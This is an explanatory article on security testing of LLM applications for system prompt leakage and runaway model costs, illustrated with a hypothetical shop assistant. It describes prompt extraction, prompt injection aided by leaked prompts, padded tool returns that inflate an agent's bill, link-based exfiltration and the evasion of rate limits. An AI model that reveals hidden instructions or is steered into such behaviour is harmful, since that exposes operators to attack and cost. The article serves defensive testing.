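# Testing large language model systems for system prompt leakage and unbounded resource consumption

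## Hidden instructions, metered computation and security testing

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a plausible continuation. Companies build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants on such models. The company that runs the application usually steers the model by placing hidden instructions before the user's words. It also pays for the model's work according to how much text goes in and comes out. Security testers therefore check for system prompt leakage, in which an outsider recovers the hidden instructions, and unbounded consumption, in which an outsider makes the application compute without limit. Both terms come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software risks many security teams use as a checklist.

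### How an application assembles a model call

When a customer types a question to the support assistant on an online shop's website, the shop's software sends a request, known as a model call, to a model that an AI company hosts. The question is only a small part of that request. The request starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for how the model should behave, such as to be polite, discuss only this shop's goods, and offer refunds up to a certain sum without asking a manager. Descriptions of any tools come next. This assistant has one tool, an order lookup, and the description gives its name, its purpose and its required input, an order number. If the question concerns returns, the software may also search the shop's internal policy documents and add the passages that match. It then adds the conversation so far, because a model by itself retains nothing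 between calls, and puts the new message last.

A normal call to the shop's assistant uses 2,000 input tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The split of these tokens below is invented but not unusual.

| Part of the call | Tokens | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 900 | No |
| Description of the order-lookup tool | 200 | No |
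| Passages from the staff returns policy | 500 | No |
| Earlier messages | 300 | Yes |
| New message | 100 | Yes |

The hidden context is the part of the model's input that the application does not show to the user. Here it consists of the system prompt, the tool description and the policy passages, which take up 1,600 of the 2,000 tokens.

Working systems often include more than this. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists the layers that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, places before a programmer's first message: a system message, tool definitions, model-specific instructions, developer instructions from configuration files, rules about what the agent may access or change, project notes and details of the working directory. Each layer has a role (system, developer or user) that indicates its priority to the model.

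A language model receives the system prompt, the question, retrieved documents and tool responses as one sequence of tokens, and computes its reply from all of it. Role labels indicate which parts the model should obey, but they are only more text in the sequence. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, slightly overstates the problem when it says the tokens carry no such sign. Developers train models to give system text more weight than user text, which produces a strong tendency but no guarantee. Databases can use parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent, so every defence lowers the probability of failure "without reaching zero".

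This is why an outsider can often recover the hidden part. The model needs the refund rule in its input to apply it, and anything in its input can affect its output. No step in between checks whether a given customer may see a given sentence. The developer can add a line telling the model not to repeat its instructions, but that line is one more instruction in the same sequence as the customer's text, which can weaken its effect. The developer can also filter the output, but this helps only when the filter recognises the text in the form the model produces.

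Prompt extraction is the recovery of a system prompt by querying or examining the system. System prompt leakage is the resulting disclosure of the prompt's wording or substance. For example, a customer could learn a refund limit set in the prompt, without seeing its text, by requesting larger and larger refunds until the assistant refuses.

The shop's order database is much easier to protect, because the model receives only the record that the lookup tool returns, and ordinary code on the shop's server can check who is asking before it returns anything. The rest of the database never enters the context, so it cannot leak from there.

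### Tokens, prices and the agent loop

Providers charge separately for input and output, and output usually costs several times more. Suppose the shop pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the assistant's normal reply runs to 300 tokens, roughly two hundred words. One call then costs:

- input: 2,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0060
- output: 300 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0045
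- total: $0.0105

A normal call therefore costs about a cent, or $10.50 per thousand calls. The reply accounts for 13% of the tokens but 43% of the cost. Measuring the damage from an attack on the shop requires a baseline like this one. The usual measure is the amplification factor, which is the resources consumed under attack divided by the baseline, and it means little unless the tester states the baseline.

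Actual price lists are more detailed. OpenAI, for example, sets separate prices for input, cached input and output, and these differ between short and long contexts. Caching matters because much of each call repeats the previous one. When two calls begin with identical text, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that text. The cached tokens still take up room in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The shop's $0.0105 was calculated without caching, so a shop that put the repeated text at the start of its prompts would pay somewhat less.

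Software can count the input tokens before it sends a call, but it cannot count the output tokens in advance. OpenAI tells its customers that an input count does not predict how many tokens the model will generate. A developer can cap the output, but a cap low enough to save money may also cut off answers to legitimate requests.

The gap between what the user sees and what the shop pays for is widest with reasoning models, which generate text while working on a problem before they write the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that these reasoning tokens are not visible through the programming interface but still occupy the context window and are billed as output. In an example from the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed output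 tokens. At the shop's prices, that call would cost $0.0555 instead of the normal $0.0105, an amplification factor of about 5.3, though the customer would see a reply of the same length.

Costs also mount when the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their results in repeated steps. Say a customer asks where a parcel is. In the first call, the model reads the 2,000 tokens and writes a short request to look up the order. The shop's software runs the lookup and receives the order record as the tool return, the text that a tool sends back to an agent. The software then appends the request and the tool return to everything it sent before and calls the model again. If the additions come to 450 tokens, the shop pays for 2,450 input tokens on the second call, including the 2,000 it already paid for on the first.

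Longer tasks go round this loop many times. If the first call reads *P* tokens and each step adds *d* more, the *n*th call reads *P* + (*n* − 1)*d*, and all *n* calls together read

*nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Over ten steps that each add 450 tokens, the shop's assistant would be billed for 40,250 input tokens, although the last call reads only 6,050. Codex works the same way. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and possibly exhaust its context window. InfoQ (2026) reports that the amount of data sent over a conversation in this loop grows quadratically, which is why caching is so important to the design.

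Systems differ in whether they feed the model's reasoning back into the prompt at each step. OpenAI's developer guide shows an example conversation in which the reasoning tokens are discarded after each step, while InfoQ describes Codex as appending reasoning to the prompt along with the tool calls. To predict a bill, a tester has to find out which applies.

In an illustrative OWASP example that appears in SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, the cost of a turn in a long session rises from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. At $3 per million tokens, $0.50 buys about 167,000 input tokens, so if input makes up nearly all of the cost, the context grows by about 1,700 tokens a turn. That rate is quite believable for an agent that reads documents or web pages, but it would be high for the shop's assistant, whose order records are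 short.

### Penetration tests and red teaming

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to exploit weaknesses in a system within an agreed scope, and it ends in a report. The owner names the targets, which for the shop might be the chat page and the order-lookup service, and the testers look for as many exploitable flaws as time allows. Red teaming starts from an adversary's goal. A red team might try to learn the shop's refund ceiling, or use one free account to make the shop spend $100 in an hour (the price of some 9,500 normal calls). It would use whatever method worked, including a long, friendly conversation with the model. AI companies also use "red teaming" for work that involves no conventional break-in, such as coaxing a model into giving dangerous advice.

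Penetration testing and red teaming tend to produce different evidence. If the lookup service returns other customers' records, a penetration tester can demonstrate the flaw once, and it will still be there the next day. But a model's output is usually somewhat random, so the same question may reveal the refund rule on one attempt and get a refusal on the next. Red teamers therefore repeat their attempts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a predefined goal. Tests of LLM applications generally need some of both, because the software around the model has ordinary security flaws too.

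Both kinds of test require permission. HackerDNA advises testers to get explicit written authorisation before testing any LLM application, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. It also advises agreeing spending limits in writing, because even a test done in good faith can cost the owner money.

Testers also differ in how much they can see. In a black-box test, the tester sees only what an ordinary user sees, which here is the chat window. In a white-box test, the owner gives the tester access to the system prompt, tool definitions, source code, logs and billing records. Grey-box tests fall in between. For example, the owner might supply a list of the tools and a test account but no code.

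What a tester can establish depends heavily on their level of access. Someone with only the chat window may obtain a text that looks like the system prompt but cannot check it against the real one. They can time the replies and measure their length but cannot count reasoning tokens, which the provider reports only to the customer who made the call, in this case the shop. A tester with white-box access can quickly check the prompt and count the tokens. This does not show how much a stranger could have worked out unaided, which an owner worried about strangers will also want to know.

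### The OWASP categories

OWASP published its first list of the ten main risks in LLM applications in 2023. It included Model Denial of Service, which covers overloading a model, and Model Theft, which is tenth in the copy of the list in course notes from LMU, an American university. System prompt leakage had no entry of its own until the 2025 edition. Cobalt's *LLM System Prompt Leakage* calls the category "an important addition" to that edition.

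OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* covers less than its title suggests. It defines the weakness as the risk that the instructions steering a model may also contain sensitive information that outsiders were not meant to discover. This information includes credentials, details of the system's architecture, internal decision rules such as a bank's transaction limits, the criteria for refusing requests, and the permissions attached to user roles. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the guardrails by using the application and watching the results, even if they never obtain the exact text. It also says that a system prompt is not a secret. Practitioners still argue over whether a leaked prompt counts as a vulnerability.

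OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that allow users "to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. Several of its examples are outages caused by floods of requests, inputs longer than the model can take, or unusually demanding questions. Another is denial of wallet, in which an attacker runs up the victim's usage charges, even if the service stays up. The category also includes copying a model by querying it en masse, which has to be measured differently, by how closely the copy matches the original.

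OWASP changed both entries in the 2026 edition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) dates to August 4. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Gal Meiri (2026), a researcher at the internet company Akamai, says the wider category may include developer instructions, internal configurations, retrieved policies, workflows, user roles, tool descriptions and permission models. For the shop, this puts the tool description and the staff returns policy in the same category as the system prompt. The grouping makes technical sense because the model reads all three in the same way and an outsider can recover any of them by the same means.

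The new edition also shifts the emphasis of Unbounded Consumption from outages to cost. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, quotes OWASP as saying that attackers can trigger expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". It lists reasoning models, image and audio input, and chains of tools among the factors that multiply the cost of one crafted request. The entry rose four places in the ranking, which now combines a practitioners' vote with incident records.

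| Edition | Hidden instructions | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No entry | LLM04 Model Denial of Service; LLM10 Model Theft |
| 2025 | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption |
| 2026 | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

After the renumbering, LLM07 stands for Misinformation and LLM10 for Improper Output Handling, so a finding that cites a number without the year could refer to either of two quite different flaws. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) checked the OWASP website on August 5 and August 12, and both times found the main page still presenting the 2025 list as the latest.

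OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, first published in December 2025. Its project leads say in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) that a risk moves to that list once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and actions that have downstream consequences. The shop's assistant keeps no memory between sessions, and its only tool looks up orders without changing anything, so it falls near the border between the two lists. Invicti notes that the Unbounded Consumption entry refers readers to the agentic list, and a tester who found the order lookup stuck in a loop could reasonably cite both lists.

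## Whether a leaked prompt or a runaway bill is a vulnerability

Suppose a tester tells the shop that its assistant recited the whole system prompt to a stranger, and that a visitor with a free account ran up $100 in model charges within an hour. The shop could fairly ask whether either is a vulnerability, which in security work usually means a weakness that lets someone get past a protection the owner relies on. Nothing malfunctioned in either case, because the model repeated text from its own input and answered the questions the visitor sent. So it matters whether the shop relied on the prompt staying hidden, and whether it had set any limit on the visitor's usage. Practitioners hold roughly three positions on leaked prompts and two on runaway bills.

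### The leak of Bing Chat's instructions

The best-known leak was also one of the earliest. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. Within days Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to recite the instructions that preceded the conversation. These included its internal code name, Sydney, an instruction not to disclose that name, and rules for the style and subject matter of its replies. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the same list by a different method, and Microsoft then confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

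Whether the leak of Microsoft's chatbot instructions was a security failure depends on what one thinks the instructions were for. The leak exposed no passwords or customer data. But a rival building a search chatbot could have copied the instructions and avoided some of the trial and error Microsoft went through. The leak also revealed the chatbot's rules to anyone who wanted to make it break them.

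### The case that a prompt is no secret

OWASP's 2025 entry on system prompt leakage says that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk". It argues that outsiders can often recover a prompt or infer its rules, so disclosure does serious harm only if the developer put something in the prompt that did not belong there or trusted the model with a decision that ordinary code should make. The remedy is to move that content out of the prompt or that decision into code, since hiding the prompt better would leave the mistake in place.

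If only a line in the prompt stops the shop's assistant from granting refunds above $50, a customer who persuades the model can get $80 without ever seeing that line, so hiding it would not protect the shop. If the refund software itself rejects anything above $50, a customer who reads the line gains very little. A database password in the prompt is an even clearer case, because training the model to refuse requests for it leaves the password there for anyone who asks more cleverly.

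Knowing a transaction limit does not let an attacker exceed it unless the model is the only thing enforcing it, in which case the fault to report is the reliance on the model. OWASP does not make this distinction in one of its own examples, a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. It warns that attackers who learn the limit could exceed it.

Information that loses its value once outsiders have it is a harder case. If all the shop's customers knew about the $50 ceiling, many with small complaints would ask for $50, and the shop would lose money even though its refund software worked as designed. OWASP's reasoning suggests that customers could find the ceiling by trial anyway, but that takes more effort than reading a published number. The loss is probably better described as a business cost than as a security flaw, though the shop may still care about it.

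Some developers have published their system prompts. Anthropic has posted those of its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI put the prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated replies. Publication was useful in xAI's case because outsiders could now see what the instructions contained.

These examples show that a large chatbot can operate with its instructions public. They are less informative about a small company whose product is mostly its prompt, because a rival who copies Claude's prompt still does not have the model. Published prompts also don't always include the whole hidden context. The Claude 4 prompts that Anthropic posted in May 2025 left out the descriptions of tools such as web search, and attackers often want to read tool descriptions most.

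*Just Ask* (2026), which studies how to extract prompts from leading models, supports the same position from the attacker's side. It concludes that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". If so, a design that depends on prompt secrecy is insecure, and a tester who finds one should report the design.

### The case that a prompt is property

Some people treat the prompt as property because many firms rent the same model as their competitors, and most of what they add is the prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, call the prompt the "secret sauce" of such products and argue that anyone who has it can essentially reproduce how the product behaves. They point to PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts. Buyers there would have little reason to pay for a prompt if its seller could not keep it private for at least a while.

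A copyist also needs to know which model the service uses, and a recovered prompt can help identify it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito ran recovered prompts on six candidate models, compared the replies with those of the service, and picked the right model for 72% of 60 test services. For a product that consists of a rented model and a prompt, knowing both gives a copyist nearly everything needed to reproduce it, at least where the developer has added no private data or software of its own.

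The question has reached the American courts. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers clinicians' medical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly trying to extract its system prompt. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway made repeated attempts, some of which mixed a request for the prompt into an ordinary question about a drug. It also alleged that Pathway used a practitioner's credentials to access the service, which was limited to medical providers. OpenEvidence called the prompt a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset". Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University who has written on trade secrets in AI, told Bloomberg Law that the lawsuit was "exactly the kind of case I was expecting".

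Pathway asked the court to dismiss the suit in June 2025. According to JD Supra, it argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any nonpublic information, and that putting such questions to a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. The court never settled the matter, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October after Doximity, which it was already suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations against Doximity.

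Writing about the Doximity suit, the lawyer Kenedy Rutledge (2025) asks whether a prompt can still be a trade secret if the model reveals it to anyone who asks. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that follows OWASP's advice and designs on the assumption that its prompt will leak may therefore find it harder to persuade a judge that it was guarding the prompt. In practice, a company can follow that advice and still protect the prompt, by keeping passwords and permission checks out of it, telling the model not to reveal it, and filtering the output. But the company is then relying on secrecy for commercial value, if not for safety, and extraction defeats a protection the owner intended. On that reading, a leak is worth reporting even if the instructions are harmless.

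### The case that a leak helps the next attack

OWASP's 2026 edition still advises assuming that outsiders can discover hidden context, but it gives a different reason to care when they do. According to Invicti's summary, the new entry treats exposure as something that makes other attacks more effective. Knowing the rules helps an attacker aim a prompt injection, which is input that makes a model act against its developer's instructions, and knowing the tools helps the attacker choose which actions to try to trigger. OWASP therefore allows a leak's severity to range from informational to critical.

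SecureFlag's training guide *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* treats a leak as a vulnerability when the leaked material would "materially increase attacker capability". In one of its scenarios, a support chatbot's prompt names the internal code for premium customers and the agent that serves them, and an attacker uses the code to pass as one of those customers. In another, the attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the model's tools. No secret has leaked and no rule has failed, but the attacker now has specific targets.

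According to its description, the shop's order-lookup tool needs only an order number. If the lookup service checks that the order belongs to the person asking, the leaked description is almost useless to an attacker. If it does not, an attacker who has read the description knows to try other people's order numbers. There are then two findings, the leak and the missing check, and nearly all of the severity comes from the missing check. Someone who does not consider the prompt secret would agree but report only the missing check. The remaining disagreement is over whether the leak should be reported separately because it showed the attacker where to look.

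Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability depends on how much an attacker could have learned without it. If watching the application's behavior would have revealed as much, the leak mostly saves the attacker time. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that leaks can weaken safety controls and enable targeted follow-on attacks. They also treat the prompt as property worth protecting, counting proprietary instructions among the things at stake. They give these risks as their reason for building AdvGuard, which detects extraction attempts spread over several messages. A tester who wants to report that a leak amplifies other attacks needs firmer evidence, ideally from trying the follow-on attack both with and without the leaked text.

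### The case that a runaway bill is a budgeting matter

Some practitioners see runaway consumption as a problem of capacity and budgets. Their best argument is that an overrun costs the same whoever causes it. Eilon Cohen, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that an attacker and an agent caught in a loop both exhaust the budget and worsen service for everyone else. Cohen recommends the same measures for both: budgets for each user and session, limits on an agent's steps, timeouts, and circuit breakers, which automatically cut off abnormal use. A company would want these measures even if all its users were honest.

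This position also avoids the question of whether the shop's visitor did anything wrong. The shop invited the public to ask questions and set no maximum, so a visitor who asks 9,500 of them has been a nuisance but has broken no written rule. On this view, the tester has found that the shop still needs to decide how much free help it can afford.

There is fairly good public evidence that overruns happen without attackers. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects and confirmed 63 incidents between 2023 and April 2026 in which an agent overran its budget. The largest cost one user about $2,150. In another, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations.

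Khan sorted these incidents, together with 47 related reports such as requests for a spending cap, into eight groups by mechanism. The largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, was retry loops, in which a program keeps resending a failed call and the provider charges for each attempt. Another 22 entries concerned difficulty seeing what an agent had cost, and 12 concerned frameworks that lacked a working cap on total spending. None of the eight groups is for attacks. The exact counts are not very reliable, since a second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the first.

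Khan rightly makes no claim about how common overruns are, because the search used words like "runaway" and "infinite loop" and so was bound to find them. The sample is also biased toward software faults, since people use an open-source project's issue tracker to report bugs in the project, while someone whose bill came from an attack would more likely go to the provider or the police. The catalogue shows that software faults alone can cause overruns across many independent projects, but not that attacks are rare by comparison.

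*I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a cost overrun that involved no attacker and no bug in the usual sense. Yue, a developer, had built a joke copy of Hacker News in which a model generated each page anew whenever someone opened it. The monthly bill for the model reached $600. Server logs showed a single address requesting pages around the clock, and it belonged to Googlebot, Google's search crawler. Each visit produced a new page with new links, so the crawler always had more to fetch.

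### The case that cheap attacks on other people's money are a security flaw

Yue's crawler was not malicious, but anyone could have done the same thing on purpose at almost no cost. The other side regards this gap between what an attacker pays and what the victim pays as the flaw. Cloud security researchers had worried about it before language models, under names such as fraudulent resource consumption and economic denial of sustainability. Kelly and colleagues defined denial of wallet in 2021 for serverless computing, in which a developer uploads code and the cloud company runs as many copies as the incoming requests need, charging for each run.

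A flood of requests can take an ordinary server offline because its capacity is fixed, but the bill stays much the same. A serverless application stays up because the cloud company keeps starting more copies, and the owner pays for all of them. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kelly and colleagues' definition of this kind of attack as forced financial exhaustion in pay-as-you-go services, and extends the idea to agents built on language models.

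Language models make the attack easier in one respect, because the content of a request affects the price of answering it. With a serverless function, the developer's code largely determines what one run costs, so the attacker has to send a great many requests. At the shop's prices, an attacker needs about 9,500 normal calls to the language model to run up a $100 bill, but only about 1,800 if each question sets off 3,000 reasoning tokens. A limit on the number of requests would treat the two kinds of call alike, which is why Invicti, in its summary of the 2026 list, calls request counting alone insufficient.

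Agents also let people who are not users run up the bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues study an attacker who controls only what a remote tool returns. An honest user asks an ordinary question, and the tool returns a padded but plausible answer. The agent keeps that answer in its context, so the provider charges for it again on every later call. The attacker needs no account with the victim and no stolen password. A per-user limit, the measure budget advocates favour most, would in this case cut off the person who asked the question.

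However, the gap in cost is not enough to define the flaw. Every free website pays for its visitors, and an honest customer of the shop also costs it a cent per question and pays nothing for the answer. An attack differs in scale, meaning how far one person can push the bill above the cost of normal use and whether anything stops them. A tester can measure both on a particular system.

A spending cap does not fully solve the problem, because it replaces an unlimited bill with a possible loss of service. If the shop stops paying for its assistant after $100 a day, an attacker who uses up the $100 early in the morning shuts the assistant off for every customer until the next morning. Zhang, Xia and colleagues make the same point about single sessions, where an attack interrupts the user's task if there is a spending limit and otherwise keeps adding to the cost. A cap is still much better than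 none because it limits the loss, but an attacker can choose when to cause that loss.

### Bills from stolen credentials

The largest published bills came from stolen credentials, rather than from runaway agents or clever questions. Thieves obtained a company's credentials, such as an API key (the code that identifies a customer to a provider), and ran models on the company's account. Researchers at the security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). In January 2025 Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service.

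In February 2026 somebody used a stolen API key belonging to a three-person software firm in Mexico to run Google's Gemini models. The firm normally spent about $180 a month, but the theft ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Press reports put the increase at about 455 times, which compares two days of theft with a month of normal use. The firm normally spent about $12 in two days, so the charges were nearly 6,900 times the usual amount for that period.

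Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google told the firm customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The developers replied that a provider should halt an account after such a jump in spending until somebody confirms the charges. Google's business customers could set controls, which Tom's Hardware describes as limits on the number of requests in one product and budget alerts in another. Budget alerts notify customers of spending but do not stop it.

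Responsibility was less clear than Google had implied. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that Truffle Security, a company that looks for exposed credentials, had found 2,863 active Google keys on the public internet that also worked for Gemini. Developers had created many of them for services such as Google Maps, where the key is often visible in a web page's code. When somebody later switched on Gemini for the same project, the old key began to work for Gemini too. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup'* adds that Google had told developers in its guidance to embed such keys. Google has since said that it detects leaked keys and blocks them from accessing Gemini. The Mexican developers deny that they knowingly exposed theirs.

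By late 2026 the practice had become a trade. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and Google's threat analysts published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) on November 2. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some groups break into companies, and others pool the stolen access and resell it. One reseller, Jet Night, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250.

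A single thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim. The calls averaged about 17 a second and cost just under $2 each, some 190 times the cost of the shop's normal call. That rate might not look odd at a large company, so a check on call volume alone could easily have missed the theft.

| Case | Cause | Cost | Period |
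|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code user (Khan) | Software loop | $235 | Four days |
| Joke news site (Yue) | Search engine's crawler | $600 | One month's bill |
| Largest incident in the catalogue (Khan) | Overrun with no reported attacker | About $2,150 | Not stated |
| Solo developer (TechRadar) | Exposed key | $15,000 | Not stated |
| Mexican software firm (Tom's Hardware) | Stolen key | $82,314 | 48 hours |
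| Company whose keys supplied Jet Night (Help Net Security) | Stolen keys | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours |

The bills from stolen or exposed keys are about 7 to more than 4,000 times as large as the others. Some difference is expected, because a thief who resells access wants to use as much as possible before the owner notices, while a software loop runs at whatever rate the program sets. Selective reporting exaggerates the difference, because large companies do not post their accidental overruns on public issue trackers and newspapers do not report losses as small as $235.

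Both sides can cite these cases. A stolen key is a security failure by anyone's definition, but a hard spending limit would have kept the Mexican firm's loss to a few hundred dollars. None of the cases involves the attack that a tester at the shop's chat window would look for, in which an outsider drives up the bill by using the application itself. Google's analysts do mention people who persuade customer-support chatbots to write code for them, but describe this as low-level theft, and the LLMjacking groups bypass the chat window. Of the bills in the table, only Yue's came from traffic to the application itself, and a search engine sent that traffic.

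A leaked prompt can lead to a runaway bill. SecureFlag describes an attacker extracting an API key from a prompt or tool description and then using it elsewhere. If the key is for a model provider, the attacker can run up charges on the owner's account.

### What would settle the disputes

Much of this disagreement is factual, starting with how easily outsiders can recover prompts. In 2023 Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito recovered at least 90% of the text of most of their test prompts from each of 11 models, for less than $1 a prompt on GPT-4. Those models are now old. Companies that regard their prompts as property could buy practical protection if developers could make extraction slow and expensive. Otherwise, almost their only option is to follow OWASP's advice and keep anything sensitive out of the prompt.

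The model may also have made up the recovered text, and an outsider usually cannot check. The Bing Chat case was unusual because two people obtained matching text and Microsoft then confirmed it. An invented prompt does not harm its supposed owner or help an attacker, so every position on leaks depends on distinguishing real prompts from invented ones.

To check whether leaks make other attacks more effective, testers have to attempt the same attack with and without the hidden text and count the successes. A large difference would justify reporting leaks separately even when they contain no secrets. If attackers do about as well by watching how the application behaves, a leak is mostly evidence about how the developer built the system.

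The cost of an attack can look enormous or trivial depending on the baseline. In the most extreme session that Zhang, Xia and colleagues recorded, the agent read 14,293 times as much input as in its first call. The most expensive attacked session in their tests cost $3.40, while no harmless session cost more than $0.025. A loss of $3.40 is small, but the total becomes serious if an attacker can start thousands of such sessions or if one session can run for days.

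Whether a runaway bill is a vulnerability depends largely on whether limits hold against someone trying to get around them. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a group in Google's report that evaded rate limits by continually replacing its accounts. Khan notes that a cap on output length may not cover reasoning tokens. If a well-set limit stops such an attacker and still lets honest customers through, runaway consumption is mainly a matter of setting that limit. If the attacker can get past the limit, or use it to lock out other customers, the operator has a security problem that a budget will not fix.

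## Planning a test

Many of the open questions about leaked prompts and runaway bills, such as what the hidden text contains and whether limits hold, are specific to each application. A test can answer them if the owner and the tester first agree on what could leak, what costs money, who might attack, what counts as failure, and what the tester may see and do.

### What could leak and what costs money

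Planning starts with an inventory of the hidden context. The shop should save an exact copy of its system prompt, tool description and staff returns policy on the day of the test, because developers edit prompts often and an outdated copy can make a genuine leak look invented. The saved copy is the ground truth, the real text that someone can later compare with what the tester recovered.

Applications made of several agents have more to inventory than the first agent's prompt. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) attacked assistants in which separate agents handled campus news and academic advising. Some of its disclosure tests targeted the names of the tools that agents use to pass work to each other, and others targeted the instructions of an agent further down the chain.

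The inventory of metered resources should go beyond tokens. Prompt Security, a vendor, also lists database searches, image and video generation, code sandboxes, paid outside services, queued jobs and retries. The shop's list is shorter:

| Resource | What drives it up |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | Long messages, long conversations, long tool returns |
| Output and reasoning tokens | Hard or open-ended questions |
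| Policy search | Each question about returns |
| Order lookup | Repeated tool calls |
| The provider's limit on calls per minute | Many calls at once |

The limit on calls per minute costs nothing, but an attacker who uses it up shuts out other customers. Retries are easy to overlook because the software library that sends the shop's calls may resend failed ones by default.

### Who might attack

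An anonymous visitor has only the chat window but can usually start over by opening a new browser session. A paying customer has an account, real orders and perhaps higher limits, but risks having the account closed by the shop. The same flaw can be serious if any visitor can exploit it and minor if only an identifiable customer can, so the tester should run the tests separately for each type of user.

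Owners most often forget the adversary who writes something the assistant reads. At the shop, this could be a courier company whose tracking updates go into the order record. If an update ran to 10,000 tokens, every later call in that conversation would cost three cents more, about four times the normal price. The courier would not see the assistant's reply, so to steal the system prompt it would also need a way to get the text out, such as a link in the reply that carries the text to the courier's server. A disclosure test for this adversary therefore has to look for such a route as well as for hidden text in the reply.

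OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, recommends putting a planted document through the application's real intake process and confirming that the search retrieves it before checking whether the model acts on it. Otherwise a failed attack could mean that the model either resisted the text or never received it. The planted text should also arrive by a route open to a real attacker, such as an edit to a shared page or a comment on a support ticket.

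### What counts as failure

OWASP advises pairing each attack with a way of detecting its success, so that software can run much of the test. For verbatim leaks, the simplest detector is a canary string, a unique marker planted in the hidden context so that its appearance in a reply proves a leak. OWASP's verification standard for LLM applications, in coky-t's Japanese translation *安全な LLM 統合 (Secure LLM Integration)*, suggests searching replies for such a marker. It also suggests measuring how random the replies look, because the search would miss a prompt leaked in encoded form.

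A canary cannot detect a customer who learns the $50 refund ceiling without seeing the text, so that needs a criterion of its own. Here is a possible set for the shop:

| Test | The shop fails if |
|---|---|
| Verbatim leak | The canary appears in any of 150 attempts |
| Refund ceiling | The tester can name the ceiling within 30 messages |
| Cost of one conversation | An anonymous visitor can push it above $1, against $0.0105 for a normal call |
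| Cost of one account | It can cost the shop more than $5 in a day |
| Ordinary service | The assistant wrongly refuses more than 2 of 200 genuine past questions |

The last row is needed because an assistant that refuses everything would pass all the others. The shop can choose its own figures. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, advises organisations to set their own thresholds before testing and rejects a universal baseline. It also offers no standard benchmark for data leakage, because sensitive material differs between applications.

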